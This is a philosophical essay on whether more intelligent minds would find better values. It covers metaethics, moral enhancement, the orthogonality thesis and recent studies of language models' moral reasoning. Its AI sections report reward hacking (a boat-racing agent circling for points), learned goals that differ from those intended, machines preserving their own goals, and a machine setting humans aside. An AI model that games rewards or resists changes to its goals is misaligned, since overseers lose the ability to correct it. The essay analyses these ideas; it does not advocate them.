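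Strictly, none of this refutes moral realism. A realist can say that there are objective facts about what people ought to do, and equally objective facts about what they ought* to do, without claiming that reality favours either. Eklund's target is the "ardent realist", who believes that reality itself favours some ways of valuing and acting over others. Many realists probably believe something like this, and it is what people usually mean when they hope that a wiser mind would discover what truly matters. McPherson's review of *Choosing Normative Concepts* draws out an unsettling consequence for ardent realists: even if all our moral beliefs were true and we acted on every one, we might still be getting something important wrong.

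### Communities without an "ought"

Eklund argues that a similar problem would arise even if "ought*" were impossible because any concept with the role of "ought" must apply to the same actions as "ought" does. The problem would then come from stranger communities, whose concepts have no straightforward counterparts among ours.

Imagine people who never ask what one person ought to do. They have a single concept for whether a household can "carry" an action, meaning that its members could go on telling the story of their family with that action in it. The concept guides what they do together, but they have no practice of blaming individuals. They could not translate Ana's question. In such a society, her relatives would talk until they found a way of spending the money that all of them could carry, which might be neither the clinic nor the headstone.

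No word in their language has the role of "ought", so we cannot use a theory of how that role determines reference to show that they are mistaken. Yet their concepts and ours lead to different actions. If Ana wonders which whole system to use, she has to ask in the terms of one system or the other, and neither question is the one she wanted to ask. Eklund calls this the "embarrassment of riches". This case is the closest to that of someone facing a new way of valuing, since a very different mind might have quite different concepts and probably would not keep ours and apply them to new things.

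### Whether one side must be mistaken

Realists can try to show that "ought" and "ought*" must refer to the same property. One model is the word "and". Anyone who accepts two claims can join them with "and", and anyone who accepts the combined claim can infer either part. Many philosophers think these rules alone determine the word's meaning, so two communities that followed them would have to mean the same thing by it. Ralph Wedgwood proposed something similar for "ought" in *The Nature of Normativity* (2007). On his view, a person who judges that she ought to do something is rationally committed to intending to do it, and "ought" refers to the property that makes such intentions correct. The people advising Ana would then be talking about the same property, so at least one community would be wrong, and a more intelligent mind could discover which.

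The comparison with "and" is of limited help. Once speakers follow the rules for "and", its meaning can't vary. But people on both planets intend to do what they judge they ought to do, and they follow that rule equally well whether it leads them to the clinic or the headstone. Wedgwood uses the idea of a correct intention to decide between them, but a critic can ask why the other community should not aim at correct* intentions. Lau finds convincing Laura and François Schroeter's argument that no plausible account of normative role can determine a unique reference.

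McPherson thinks the strategy would not give ardent realists what they want even if it worked. He imagines a word that follows the rules for "and" until a certain date and the rules for "or" afterwards. Its rules may fix its meaning completely, but nobody would conclude that reality favours using it. Lau makes a similar point with a capricious god who prevents humans from using any moral concepts but their own. We would then have no rival concepts to worry about, but no reason to feel vindicated either.

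Billy Dunaway and McPherson suggested in 2016 that some properties attract reference. The idea comes from David Lewis, who thought that some properties mark deeper divisions in nature than others, and that words tend to refer to these even when speakers' use fits them imperfectly. People who mistook pyrite for gold were wrong because "gold" already referred to a particular metal, not to everything yellow and shiny. If there is a similarly deep moral property, "ought" could refer to it on both planets. Ana's advisers would then be disagreeing about the same property, and at least one side would be mistaken.

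This version makes moral discovery easy to understand, since people could use a word for centuries before anyone knew much about what it referred to. But Lau notes that Dunaway accepts that several properties might be about equally good candidates for what the word refers to. Eklund makes the more basic objection that a property can be fundamental in nature without mattering much. For example, electric charge is more fundamental than pain, but nobody thinks it deserves more of our concern.

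McPherson prefers to break the symmetry directly. He begins by noting that some rival standards are harmless. A chess player ought to make a certain move by the rules of good chess but ought not to by the rules of etiquette, because it would humiliate her opponent. This conflict isn't alarming, because neither standard is supposed to have final authority over what she does. McPherson uses "authoritatively normative" only for properties that do have this authority, and he thinks the idea that two of them could conflict makes no sense. On his view, if paying the clinic has such a property, buying the headstone cannot. Eklund would ask why having this property matters more than having some property*. McPherson replies that mattering consists in having it, so anyone who insists on the symmetry is denying that authoritative properties exist.

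This seems a fair answer to the charge that ardent realism makes no sense. It helps Ana less, because the other community will claim that its own property is the authoritative one, and McPherson doesn't offer a test. Lau compares this situation to one in which two groups are given a bag of cubes and spheres and have to take out everything with a certain unknown property. One group can say that the cubes have it and the other that the spheres do, but neither can explain what shape has to do with it. Chemists avoided this difficulty with water because they could define it as H₂O and then support the definition by experiment, but nobody knows what experiment would show that a moral concept has authority.

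*Normative concepts and the return to Eden* (2022) suggests another way for realists to put Ana's question. Some representations resemble what they represent more closely than others, in quality and structure, so she could ask whether "ought" or "ought*" more faithfully represents the moral property it stands for. That question at least has an answer that neither concept guarantees in advance. But Ana might still wonder why she should be guided by the more faithful concept if she has no wish to promote the property it represents.

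In *Understanding the Alternative Normative Concepts*, Spiller (2026) argues that Eklund assumes one disputable view of what makes two normative concepts different, and that on other views the supposed alternatives are not alternatives. That would put the burden of proof back on Eklund. Communities with no counterpart to "ought", like the imagined households, would probably still need a separate answer, since their concepts differ from ours in role as well as in what they apply to.

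### Expressivism and the decision about what to do

Expressivists seem well placed to say that Ana's advisers disagree. In their view, saying that she ought to buy the headstone expresses something like approval of her buying it, and people who approve of incompatible actions are in conflict whatever properties their words refer to. Golub develops this idea into a reply to Eklund. If "wrong" expresses the same kind of attitude and has the same social function in both communities, they share a single concept. The question of what the word refers to is then the ordinary moral question of which actions are wrong. A utilitarian could argue that breaking a pointless promise is not wrong on either planet, and if her argument succeeds, the other community is mistaken.

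Golub adds that this does not require the concepts to match exactly. Suppose that another community's "ought" is a little more forceful, like our "must". If we tell people they ought to give away much of their income and the other community tells them to keep most of it, the two groups still disagree, because nobody can follow both.

Eklund rejects this reply in his 2026 article. Golub says that moral argument can settle which community is right. But a claim can't be shown to be true unless it is true, so Golub still has to explain why our claims are true and theirs are false. If the explanation is that the world is a certain way, realists can give it too. If it is that the role of "ought" picks out one property, it faces the objections to Wedgwood's view. Expressivists also often say that calling a claim true adds nothing to asserting it. That would let Ana's friends on Earth call their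 own advice true, but people on Moral Twin Earth could do the same.

Eklund takes a similar view of Allan Gibbard's concept of "ought", on which someone who has settled what she ought to do has settled what to do. Perhaps every creature that deliberates needs a concept like that, but it does not follow that they all apply it to the same things.

Golub can fairly answer that Eklund wants something nobody could have. If asking which values reality favours only makes sense as a moral question, then only moral argument can answer it, and expressivists can argue about morality as well as anyone. Golub accepts that the other community may have equally good arguments for its own view, but regards this as the familiar problem of moral disagreement, which every realist already faces. The dispute therefore depends on whether reality could favour a way of valuing in some sense beyond the moral one.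 Nobody has yet explained that sense clearly, which is some reason to side with Golub.

It is also a reason to accept that Ana has no further question to ask. She ought to pay the clinic, she ought* to buy the headstone, and there are no more facts of this kind to find. Eklund says this may be his own view. Justin Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg explain why something still feels open. Ana has to decide what to do, and a decision isn't a belief, so it can't be true or false. On this account, a person could learn everything a more intelligent mind knew about value, agree with all of it, and still have to choose whether to live by it.

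### What could count as valuing at all

The other communities discussed so far have had recognisable values. A sufficiently strange mind might follow rules that we would hesitate to call values at all, and two philosophers have tried to say what can count as a value.

Philippa Foot argued in *Moral Beliefs* (1958) that people cannot count just anything as good. She imagined a moral eccentric who says that someone is a good man because he clasps and unclasps his hands, and never turns north-north-east after turning south-south-west. Saying this solemnly or feeling strongly about it would not make it a moral opinion. The eccentric would have to supply background connecting the rule with a recognisable point, such as avoiding harm or meeting a need. Foot thought the same about attitudes. A man cannot be proud of the sky unless he believes it is somehow his or that he has done something for it.

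Her test is useful, but people can misapply it. A doctor in 1840 who insisted on washing his hands between patients might have looked eccentric, because nobody knew about germs. A more intelligent mind could likewise follow rules whose point depended on facts we had not discovered. A rule that looks arbitrary therefore gives us reason to ask for the background, and to dismiss the rule only if we find none. The test also doesn't rule out "ought*", since keeping a promise to a dying man has an obvious point.

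Donald Davidson's limit concerns whether we could identify another mind's concepts at all. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that an interpreter of strangers' speech has to assume that they are right about most things. If they say a certain word whenever it rains, she can guess that it means rain only by supposing that they usually notice the weather. If she could translate nothing they said, she would have no good reason to think they were speaking. She can make sense of a few untranslatable concepts, but only because she understands most of the rest. Davidson later made a similar argument about values, that someone who found nothing familiar in what a creature wanted could not work out what it wanted.

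Davidson considered the reply that a chain of translators might help. We might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might tell us that they can translate Plutonian, which we cannot translate ourselves. He answered that we would then have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian word for "translate".

Nagel objected to Davidson's argument in *The View from Nowhere* by imagining a community of people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, or recognise that adults discussing it were making sense. If one of them suspected that there were truths none of them could grasp, he would be right. The example seems to show that there can be concepts that some thinkers could never interpret. But Davidson's argument can survive in a weaker form, because the nine-year-olds would have little reason to believe any particular report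 of such a concept. Similarly, if humans could interpret nothing about what another mind cared for, they would have no evidence that it had found a new value, even if it had.

Most proposals for new values fall between the familiar and the unintelligible. Imagine beings who spend part of each year as one mind and the rest as two. When the halves rejoin, some of what each has become does not survive. The beings have an attitude that humans roughly translate as "tending". A half that tends well avoids experiences, even very enjoyable ones, that would crowd out what the other half might bring back. The beings consider it a disgrace to tend badly. They explain that tending is unlike love, because it is directed at someone who does not exist yet, and unlike prudence, because it often leaves them worse off. Humans can learn all this and predict quite accurately what a half will do, but no human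 has felt tending.

Tending passes Foot's test because we can recognise its point, which is to stop one half from ruining a life that both will share. It would fail if the beings cared only about not turning north-north-east and could not say why. It also passes Davidson's test, because people can interpret most of what the beings want and say, and can learn what the beings count as tending badly. People can do this without having the feeling themselves, just as someone born deaf can learn which chords musicians hear as tense and which they hear as a release.

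That makes tending a way of valuing, but not necessarily a new one. A sceptic could say it is only loyalty combined with self-denial. If the beings always behaved as loyal and self-denying people would, and gave the same reasons, the sceptic would probably be right. If they regularly disagreed with such people about what to forgive and what to condemn, the sceptic would have to try other combinations of familiar attitudes. After enough of those failed, it would be reasonable to call tending new.

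### What each theory lets people call a discovery

Even then, people could know all about tending and still not know whether they had been missing something valuable or had merely met a different kind of creature. Which answer they can give depends on what they think makes moral claims true.

Ardent realists can call tending a discovery in the fullest sense. If what the other half might become really deserves this response from anyone capable of it, then the beings have noticed something that humans overlooked. Realists must also explain how the beings' words and ours can be about the same property, as Wedgwood, Dunaway and McPherson try to do. Realists who follow Boyd may have to say that the beings have made genuine discoveries about what is good*, from which humans can learn nothing about what is good.

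Relativists can say that tending is right by the beings' standards. For the beings, working out what tending requires in a difficult case can be a real discovery, much as judges can discover what a law implies. For humans with other standards, the same finding is information about someone else's values. Constructivists hold that a procedure of reasoning determines moral truth for humans, and they will ask whether that procedure would lead humans to approve of tending. If it would, people could discover by reflection that they had reason to respect tending or even to want it. If not, they could regard it as a preference that suits beings who divide.

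Expressivists can call tending a discovery too, but in saying so they endorse it. Someone who has never felt the attitude can still approve of those who feel it, and think that nobody should prevent the halves from tending each other. But she cannot sincerely call it a discovery while remaining neutral about whether it is worth having. Error theorists will deny that the beings have found any moral truths, since they think there are none to find. But they can agree with everyone else that the first being to feel this way discovered that minds can care like that.

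## Whether greater intelligence would bring better values

Seeing what is right and being moved by it are separate abilities, so a mind could discover what is valuable and do nothing about it. A man may know that he ought to visit his lonely father, and be able to explain why, but spend every Sunday watching football. His father's neighbour may care a great deal about the old man but bring him cakes that are bad for his diabetes.

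Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that machines will become more moral as they become more intelligent. But intelligence could help a mind see what is right without making it care. For the same reason, examples of clever, wicked people don't show that intelligence is no help in working out what is right.

### Enhanced humans

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned about cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other methods to make people better at thinking. They argued that smarter people would speed up science, which would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people, a few of whom would want to use them. They concluded that humanity also urgently needs better motives, and should look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

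The philosopher John Harris thinks that better reasoning is the main route to better conduct. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argues that racial prejudice, unlike a fear of spiders, usually rests on beliefs about other people that education can show to be false. A drug that weakened hostile feelings might also weaken feelings that morality needs, such as a strong aversion to someone who has tortured one's relative. He adds that many dangers do not come from wickedness. Asteroids and new diseases call for better science, and a foolish, careless person with a powerful technology could do as much damage as a malicious one.

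Harris's best evidence is that racism has declined greatly over the past century without anyone altering people's brains. But he credits public disapproval and legislation as well as education, and disapproval and legislation can change what people do without improving their reasoning. Persson and Savulescu (2011) agree in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that learning the facts helps, but deny that it removes every xenophobic reaction. They cite the massacres in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as evidence that such hostility can lie hidden and then break out.

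Persson and Savulescu also argue that intelligence adds more to people's power to harm than to their power to help. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly any will ever have the chance to save as many. Harris replies with the case of Jasper Schuringa, who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu answer that Schuringa could save those people only because someone else had put them in danger. A life depends on many conditions, and a killer has to remove only one, while a rescuer who restores one still leaves the person depending on all the rest.

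Persson and Savulescu suggest that millions of people may gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century. If a million people could each start a lethal epidemic, and one in 100,000 of them wanted to (both figures are invented), about ten would try. If each person decides independently, the chance that nobody tries is roughly one in 22,000. Halving the proportion of willing attackers raises that chance only to about one in 150. Even if moral enhancement cut the proportion to a hundredth of its original level, the chance of an attack would still be nearly 10 per cent.

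The example supports Persson and Savulescu's fear, but it also shows how much moral enhancement would have to achieve, and by their own account nobody yet knows how to produce it. Restricting access to dangerous materials would have the same effect on the figures by reducing the number of possible attackers, and governments already know something about how to do that. Persson and Savulescu want cognitive enhancement to continue alongside the search for moral enhancement, partly because scientists may need to be cleverer to discover how to improve motives.

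The dispute later turned to whether moral knowledge needs help from feeling. In *How to Be Good* (2016), Harris says that someone who feels little sympathy for the distant poor does not have a moral problem, since he only has to know what is right and that he ought to do it. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, think this sounds like Socrates' view that anyone who knows what is good will do it. Yet Harris admits that people are often weak-willed. He compares the remedy to "stiffening the sinews", and Persson and Savulescu reply that this can only mean strengthening a motive.

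Harris (2016) answers in *Moral Blindness* that being good means choosing for reasons, based on evidence and argument, and not just being well motivated. Persson and Savulescu can accept this, because they also think that sympathy needs guidance. Without it, people sympathise more with suffering they can see than with suffering far away. Harris also worries that biological changes would take away people's freedom to do wrong, and that without this freedom there would be no virtue in doing right. Tom Douglas, another defender of moral enhancement, points out in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that people can already have the capacity to act well and still want help using it.

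Intelligence can give some of that help. A woman who knows that she will spend whatever is in her account can arrange for a charity to collect its share on payday. She uses foresight to make up for a weak will because she already cares a little about the people the charity helps. Someone who cared nothing for them could use the same foresight to avoid being asked to give. Harris's case for cognitive enhancement is therefore strongest for people who already have some moral motivation, as most people do, and it cannot simply be extended to minds that may have none.

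Harris himself is less trusting of machines. Persson and Savulescu imagined a "God Machine", a computer that would read everyone's thoughts and intervene whenever someone was about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape. Harris objects that such a machine would have to think for itself, and that it might conclude that what people see tempts them and arrange for all future children to be born blind.

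### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) gave a general reason for this kind of distrust in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that a mind could in principle have almost any final goal, however clever or stupid it was. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

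The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which goals are likely or easy to give a machine. Bostrom thinks a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build in than anything like human values. He also thinks people could often predict a machine's goals from what its designers intended, or from the human brain it was copied from. He allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very stupid mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

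In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says that such exceptions make the thesis false if taken literally, and he defends a narrower version that excludes them. A critic of this version would have to name a goal that no highly capable machine could have. Armstrong asks the critic to imagine a society with a million years, vast resources and a strong incentive to build a machine with that goal. It is hard to believe that the society would have to fail. But we can infer little from his argument about the machines that people are likely to build, and he says its practical lesson is that designers cannot rely on intelligence to supply good goals.

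Examples of individual scientists can settle little about whether greater intelligence brings better values. Leonard Dung, a philosopher who defends the thesis, repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many of those who left Germany were Jewish, and needed no unusual insight to see what was wrong with Nazism. Armstrong mentions the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, who did support it, but such cases show only that a brilliant person can have terrible aims.

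A paperclip-making machine would have a strange goal, but it would not be valuing in a new way, because wanting more of something is a familiar attitude, whatever the thing is. Philippa Foot would probably also say that the machine could not count as thinking paperclips good unless it could explain the point of having so many.

Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine would normally have a reason to keep its goal, even a silly one. A machine that wants to make paperclips, for example, is more likely to make many of them in future if it still wants to. Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he came to support the other side, he might go and play for them, so the change would be bad by his present standards. There are exceptions. A machine might change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or because one of its goals was to become compassionate,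 though in the second case it would already care about being good.

### Goals too complicated to write down

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues that a superintelligent machine might have to reason its way to ethics. He starts with the difficulty of defining a paperclip. Someone who told a machine to make paperclips would have to explain whether staples count, and whether a clip too small to hold paper does. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that a machine with a complicated goal would have to learn what the goal was.

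Petersen proposes that a machine can correct its final goal by using coherence, the fit among all its beliefs and aims. If the machine used some other standard, meeting that standard would seem to be its real final goal. If it used no standard, the change would be arbitrary and the machine would have learned nothing. Coherence avoids this problem, on Petersen's account, because it is too general to be a goal itself. The process would be close to reaching reflective equilibrium. For instance, the machine might consider whether "paperclip" was really supposed to include a clip that can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips.

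Petersen then argues that coherence would lead the machine to consider other people's goals. A plan that takes years depends on the machine's future selves continuing it. Because software can copy, divide and rewrite itself, there may be no clear answer to whether the one that finishes the plan is the same individual or a descendant. The machine would therefore learn to treat its successors' projects as continuous with its own. It would also see that its designers had made it as part of their own projects, which grew out of other people's. Petersen thinks that if it tried to make all these goals fit together, it would be doing what ethical people do.

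The backward step is the least convincing. Suppose a couple have a daughter so that someone will take over the farm. When she learns this, she understands why she exists, but she could still become a dentist without being incoherent. Similarly, a machine could understand why people wanted paperclips and see no reason to want them itself. It might consult its designers' intentions if it were unsure of its goal, but those intentions would be evidence about the goal only if it already aimed to do what they had meant.

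A coherent agent can also be cruel. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen hopes to avoid this result by adding his claims about successors and designers, so his argument depends on them. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. The estimate reflects how many claims have to be true together. Six independent claims, each 80 per cent likely, would have only a 26 per cent chance of all being true.

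Petersen also admits that his argument may not apply to a machine with a simple goal. Programmers might be able to specify an exact type of paperclip, down to its alloy and dimensions, and tell the machine to make as many as it can. Such a machine would have nothing to work out about its goal, and so no need to consider anyone else's.

### What reason can reveal

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend a realist view that reason can reveal moral truths without relying on a prior goal. Following the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, they hold that careful thought shows one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's. They use this principle to answer Street's argument that evolution has distorted moral judgement. Natural selection cannot easily explain equal concern for strangers, because creatures that gave their food to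 strangers would probably have left fewer descendants.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people discovered by reasoning the principle that everyone's good matters equally. The ability to reason evolved because it helped people survive, but they could then use it for other things, such as advanced mathematics. If this is right, a mind that reasoned much better than humans do should be able to see that the principle is true.

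An anti-realist can offer another explanation, that people may have begun with an evolved sympathy for those close to them, which reasoning then widened in the way Singer described in *The Expanding Circle*. Reasoning would then explain why sympathy spread, but it would have needed some sympathy to start from. A mind that cared about nobody would have no sympathy for reasoning to widen, and it could be just as consistent as one that cared about everybody.

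Even if reason reveals the principle, a further argument is needed to show that a mind which saw it would act on it. According to the mathematician Olle Häggström, this argument would have to assume that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligent machine could know them, and that judging an act to be right necessarily gives a person some motive to do it. The last assumption is a strong form of moral internalism. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that 65 per cent of the specialists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. He adds that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists, so fewer philosophers hold both views than those figures might suggest.

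Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor might write excellent books on ethics and give students wise advice, yet feel no inclination at all to do what he says is right. An internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but will say that he does not sincerely judge anything to be right and only uses the words as other people do. Similarly, if a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it had never made a real moral judgement, but that conclusion would not protect anyone from the machine.

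Bostrom also argues that a machine could be excellent at planning, and dangerous for that reason, even if a fully rational mind would have to understand moral truths and act on them. The machine could lack that part of rationality. The online essay *the domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, they would rule out far more combinations of goals and intelligence than Bostrom allows. But they would do so only if every mind that became good at planning also came to understand them, which is the point in dispute.

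Peter Railton suggests why intelligence and good values might develop together. A creature learns about the world by responding to what is relevant and ignoring what is not, and he thinks that learning to notice what matters morally may depend on the same capacity. He cites evidence that psychopaths also have problems with nonmoral kinds of thinking. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its mind. Dung replies that moral understanding differs from moral motivation, so a machine might notice everything that matters morally and still be indifferent to it.

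Dung's reply works if Railton means only that an intelligent machine would recognise suffering. If he also means that it would tend to care, only evidence about how minds develop could show whether he is right. Psychopaths are weak evidence, because they are humans in whom something has gone wrong, and a machine might become intelligent in a way no human does.

Critics also point out that humans often reconsider what they ultimately want. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives such as eating and breathing, which they do not revise. This is doubtful, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. His better answer is that humans and machines acquire their goals in different ways, so people's ability to reason about their goals is not much evidence that a machine would change its own.

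### How engineers give machines goals

Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, which engineers use in training most of the best AI systems. The engineers choose a rule for giving rewards, and the system gradually learns to act in ways that earn more of them. The same method can teach a system to win at chess or to lose, depending on which result they reward. The system's skill does not determine the rule, so skill and goal seem to vary independently, much as Bostrom says.

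In 2016 OpenAI described a system it had trained on a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The system scored highly by going round in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. A cleverer system would not necessarily have raced properly, since it might have found an even better way to collect points.

Dung mentions two limits to this evidence. First, a system can learn one game under almost any rule, but perhaps only certain rules could produce a mind able to handle every kind of problem. If so, general intelligence would restrict a machine's possible goals. Second, some systems learn by copying examples, without rewards, which makes it harder to say what their goals are or whether they have any.

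A system may also learn a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot for tidying rooms, and every untidy room in its training has a red floor. It might learn to tidy rooms with red floors and ignore the others. Engineers therefore cannot infer a system's goals from the rewards they gave it. But this does not support the idea that intelligence brings good values, since the robot learned a goal that was neither good nor what anyone intended.

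Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before engineers train them with rewards. That writing includes nearly every published moral argument, so it gives them plenty of material for learning what people think is right. Researchers still have to test the models to find out how they will act.

### Machines that are better than people

In an article for the University of Cambridge, the philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold argue that copying human values into powerful machines would be dangerous, since humans treat one another and other animals so badly. They want machines to be superhuman ethically as well as cognitively. Such machines, they argue, should be better than people at finding a way to a much better world, if there is one.

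Price and Vold recognise that people would first have to tell the machines what to look for, though people are confused about this themselves and communities disagree. They call this the "getting started" problem. It involves both abilities that an ethical machine would need, since a machine might understand the instruction to seek a better world but not want to follow it, or be eager to follow it but misunderstand what "better" meant. Its intelligence would help mainly with the misunderstanding, and only if it wanted to be corrected.

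Price and Vold's "destination" problem is that people might lose their freedom even if everything went well. An AI that allocated treatment in a health system could be fairer than senior doctors, but the doctors would lose some of their discretion. A machine might also stop people from favouring their own group. Price and Vold note that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when governments stopped people keeping slaves or sending children to work in factories. But they fear a future in which people live in a "well-curated moral zoo" and do not notice the limits on their freedom.

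In *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015), Tim Mulgan, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, considers a worse possibility, that a machine might find the true values and learn from them that humans do not matter. He accepts that a very powerful machine could have any aim. But he argues that a machine reliably friendly to people would have to understand from the inside what it is like to suffer, or to have a goal and fail to reach it. Such a machine would be a rational agent, and if Kant was right, the values of rational agents converge.

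Those values need not favour humans. In trying to understand the universe, the machine might discover a god or a cosmic purpose and give up its earlier aims to serve that instead. According to his University of St Andrews page, Tim Mulgan is developing the view that the universe has a purpose to which human beings are irrelevant. A friendly machine that discovered such a purpose might set people aside with regret. Mulgan concludes that trying to build a friendly machine could leave humanity worse off than not trying.

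De Lazari-Radek and Singer's principle would rule out the most extreme version of this, because every human's good would count for something. But if the energy that keeps one person comfortable could support a thousand happier digital minds, a perfectly impartial machine might still choose the digital minds. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, asks whether a single being could also matter more than a single human, as most people think a human matters more than a frog.

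Dung thinks that if humanity's extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. Someone who believes that people may give special weight to those they love could reply that people may resist, just as a mother may refuse to give up her child's place in a lifeboat even if a stranger's child would have a happier life. If this view is right, an impartial machine would have missed something about morality, however intelligent it was.

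The danger Mulgan describes also depends on reasoning being able to change a machine's final goals. If Bostrom is right that machines would normally protect their goals, a friendly machine would try to stay friendly, and a paperclip-maker would go on making paperclips. If reasoning could lead the paperclip-maker to stop, it might also lead the friendly machine to conclude that it had been wrong to care so much about humans.

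## Studies of moral reasoning in AI systems

Mulgan and Bostrom write about machines that nobody has built. Large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, already give people moral advice. Researchers can test how well these models reason about right and wrong, and whether more reflection changes their answers.

### How well models reason about dilemmas

One of the most favourable recent assessments reanalyses a test on which models had done badly. The original test, *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked as a kindness. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote and weighted more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas. Another AI model then checked which criteria each tested model had met in the reasoning it wrote before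 answering.

The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, met 72 to 86 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 27 to 65 per cent of those about weighing one consideration against another. Their scores had almost no relation to their results in mathematics and coding. The largest model in a family was never the best, perhaps partly because smaller models write out more of their thinking, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. When scores were corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

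Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the test compared different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good answer might contain, while the models just wrote answers. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to list criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89 per cent of the philosophers' criteria and GPT-5.4 covered 88 per cent. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the test's own rule against favouring one line of argument. When they had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria in more general terms, the models' average score rose from 71 to 89 out of 100.

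This is good evidence that models can identify the considerations people think relevant. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, because a long list can cover most of another list without showing which items matter most, and a more general criterion is easier to meet. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' lists, so the exercise hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that nobody can compare the models' scores with human performance until people have done the same analysis.

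Other researchers have asked the public to rate AI models' moral evaluations and advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without saying which were which, and participants rated the model's as better. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", the New York Times column that Appiah writes, and Americans rated the model's slightly higher. Zhu and Lazar describe this as a finding about perceived expertise. Many of the slaveholders whom John Woolman visited would presumably have rated his advice badly, so ratings measure how readers respond to advice and don't establish whether it is right.

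*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared models' choices in 100 dilemmas with the votes of human participants. The models agreed with people's quick, intuitive votes in 62 to 88 per cent of cases. Where they disagreed, a model could have had moral insight that people lacked or could have made a mistake, and we can't tell which from the percentage.

### Whether more thinking changes the verdict

Many current models can either answer at once or write out their reasoning first, so researchers can compare the same model's answers with and without reasoning. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 scenarios in both modes. Reasoning reversed the verdict in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. Some of these reversals may be noise, because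 a model sometimes gave different verdicts when Madur repeated a question in the same mode.

Madur also had the models name the moral theory behind each verdict. The theory changed more often than the verdict did, in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios. A model that keeps its verdict but changes its theory might have found a better justification, or it might equally be choosing a theory arbitrarily.

The five models disagreed about 21 of the scenarios when they answered without reasoning. In these, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. Reflection may have brought the models closer together, but some of the increase could be chance, because Madur chose those scenarios for the models' initial disagreement. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement hardly changed, from 0.78 without reasoning to 0.79 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and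 1 is perfect agreement.

The results were more promising for ten sets of scenarios, where those within each set differed only in details such as a person's race or religion. DeepSeek's verdict varied within three of the sets without reasoning, but within only one with reasoning. People of most moral outlooks would call that an improvement, though ten sets are very few. The models also did little reflecting. Claude used an average of 33 tokens (words or parts of words), about one sentence, although Qwen used 2,639. Madur, an independent researcher, wrote all the scenarios and describes the results as modest.

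### Models in conversation

Discussion gives models more opportunity to change their answers. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models debate everyday conflicts in pairs. In most cases they agreed in the first round. But before any debate, GPT judged the person describing the conflict blameless in 79 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 51 to 56 per cent for Claude and Gemini. Models sometimes revised their verdicts in later rounds, and the rules of the debate influenced their judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman similarly found that the order of cases influenced the judgements of the philosophers they tested.

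In longer conversations, models tend to settle into their own habits. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, sometimes pairing a model with a copy of itself. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar wording and content were close together. When models debated copies of themselves, different models' conversations started close together and then moved apart, each towards a region typical of its model.

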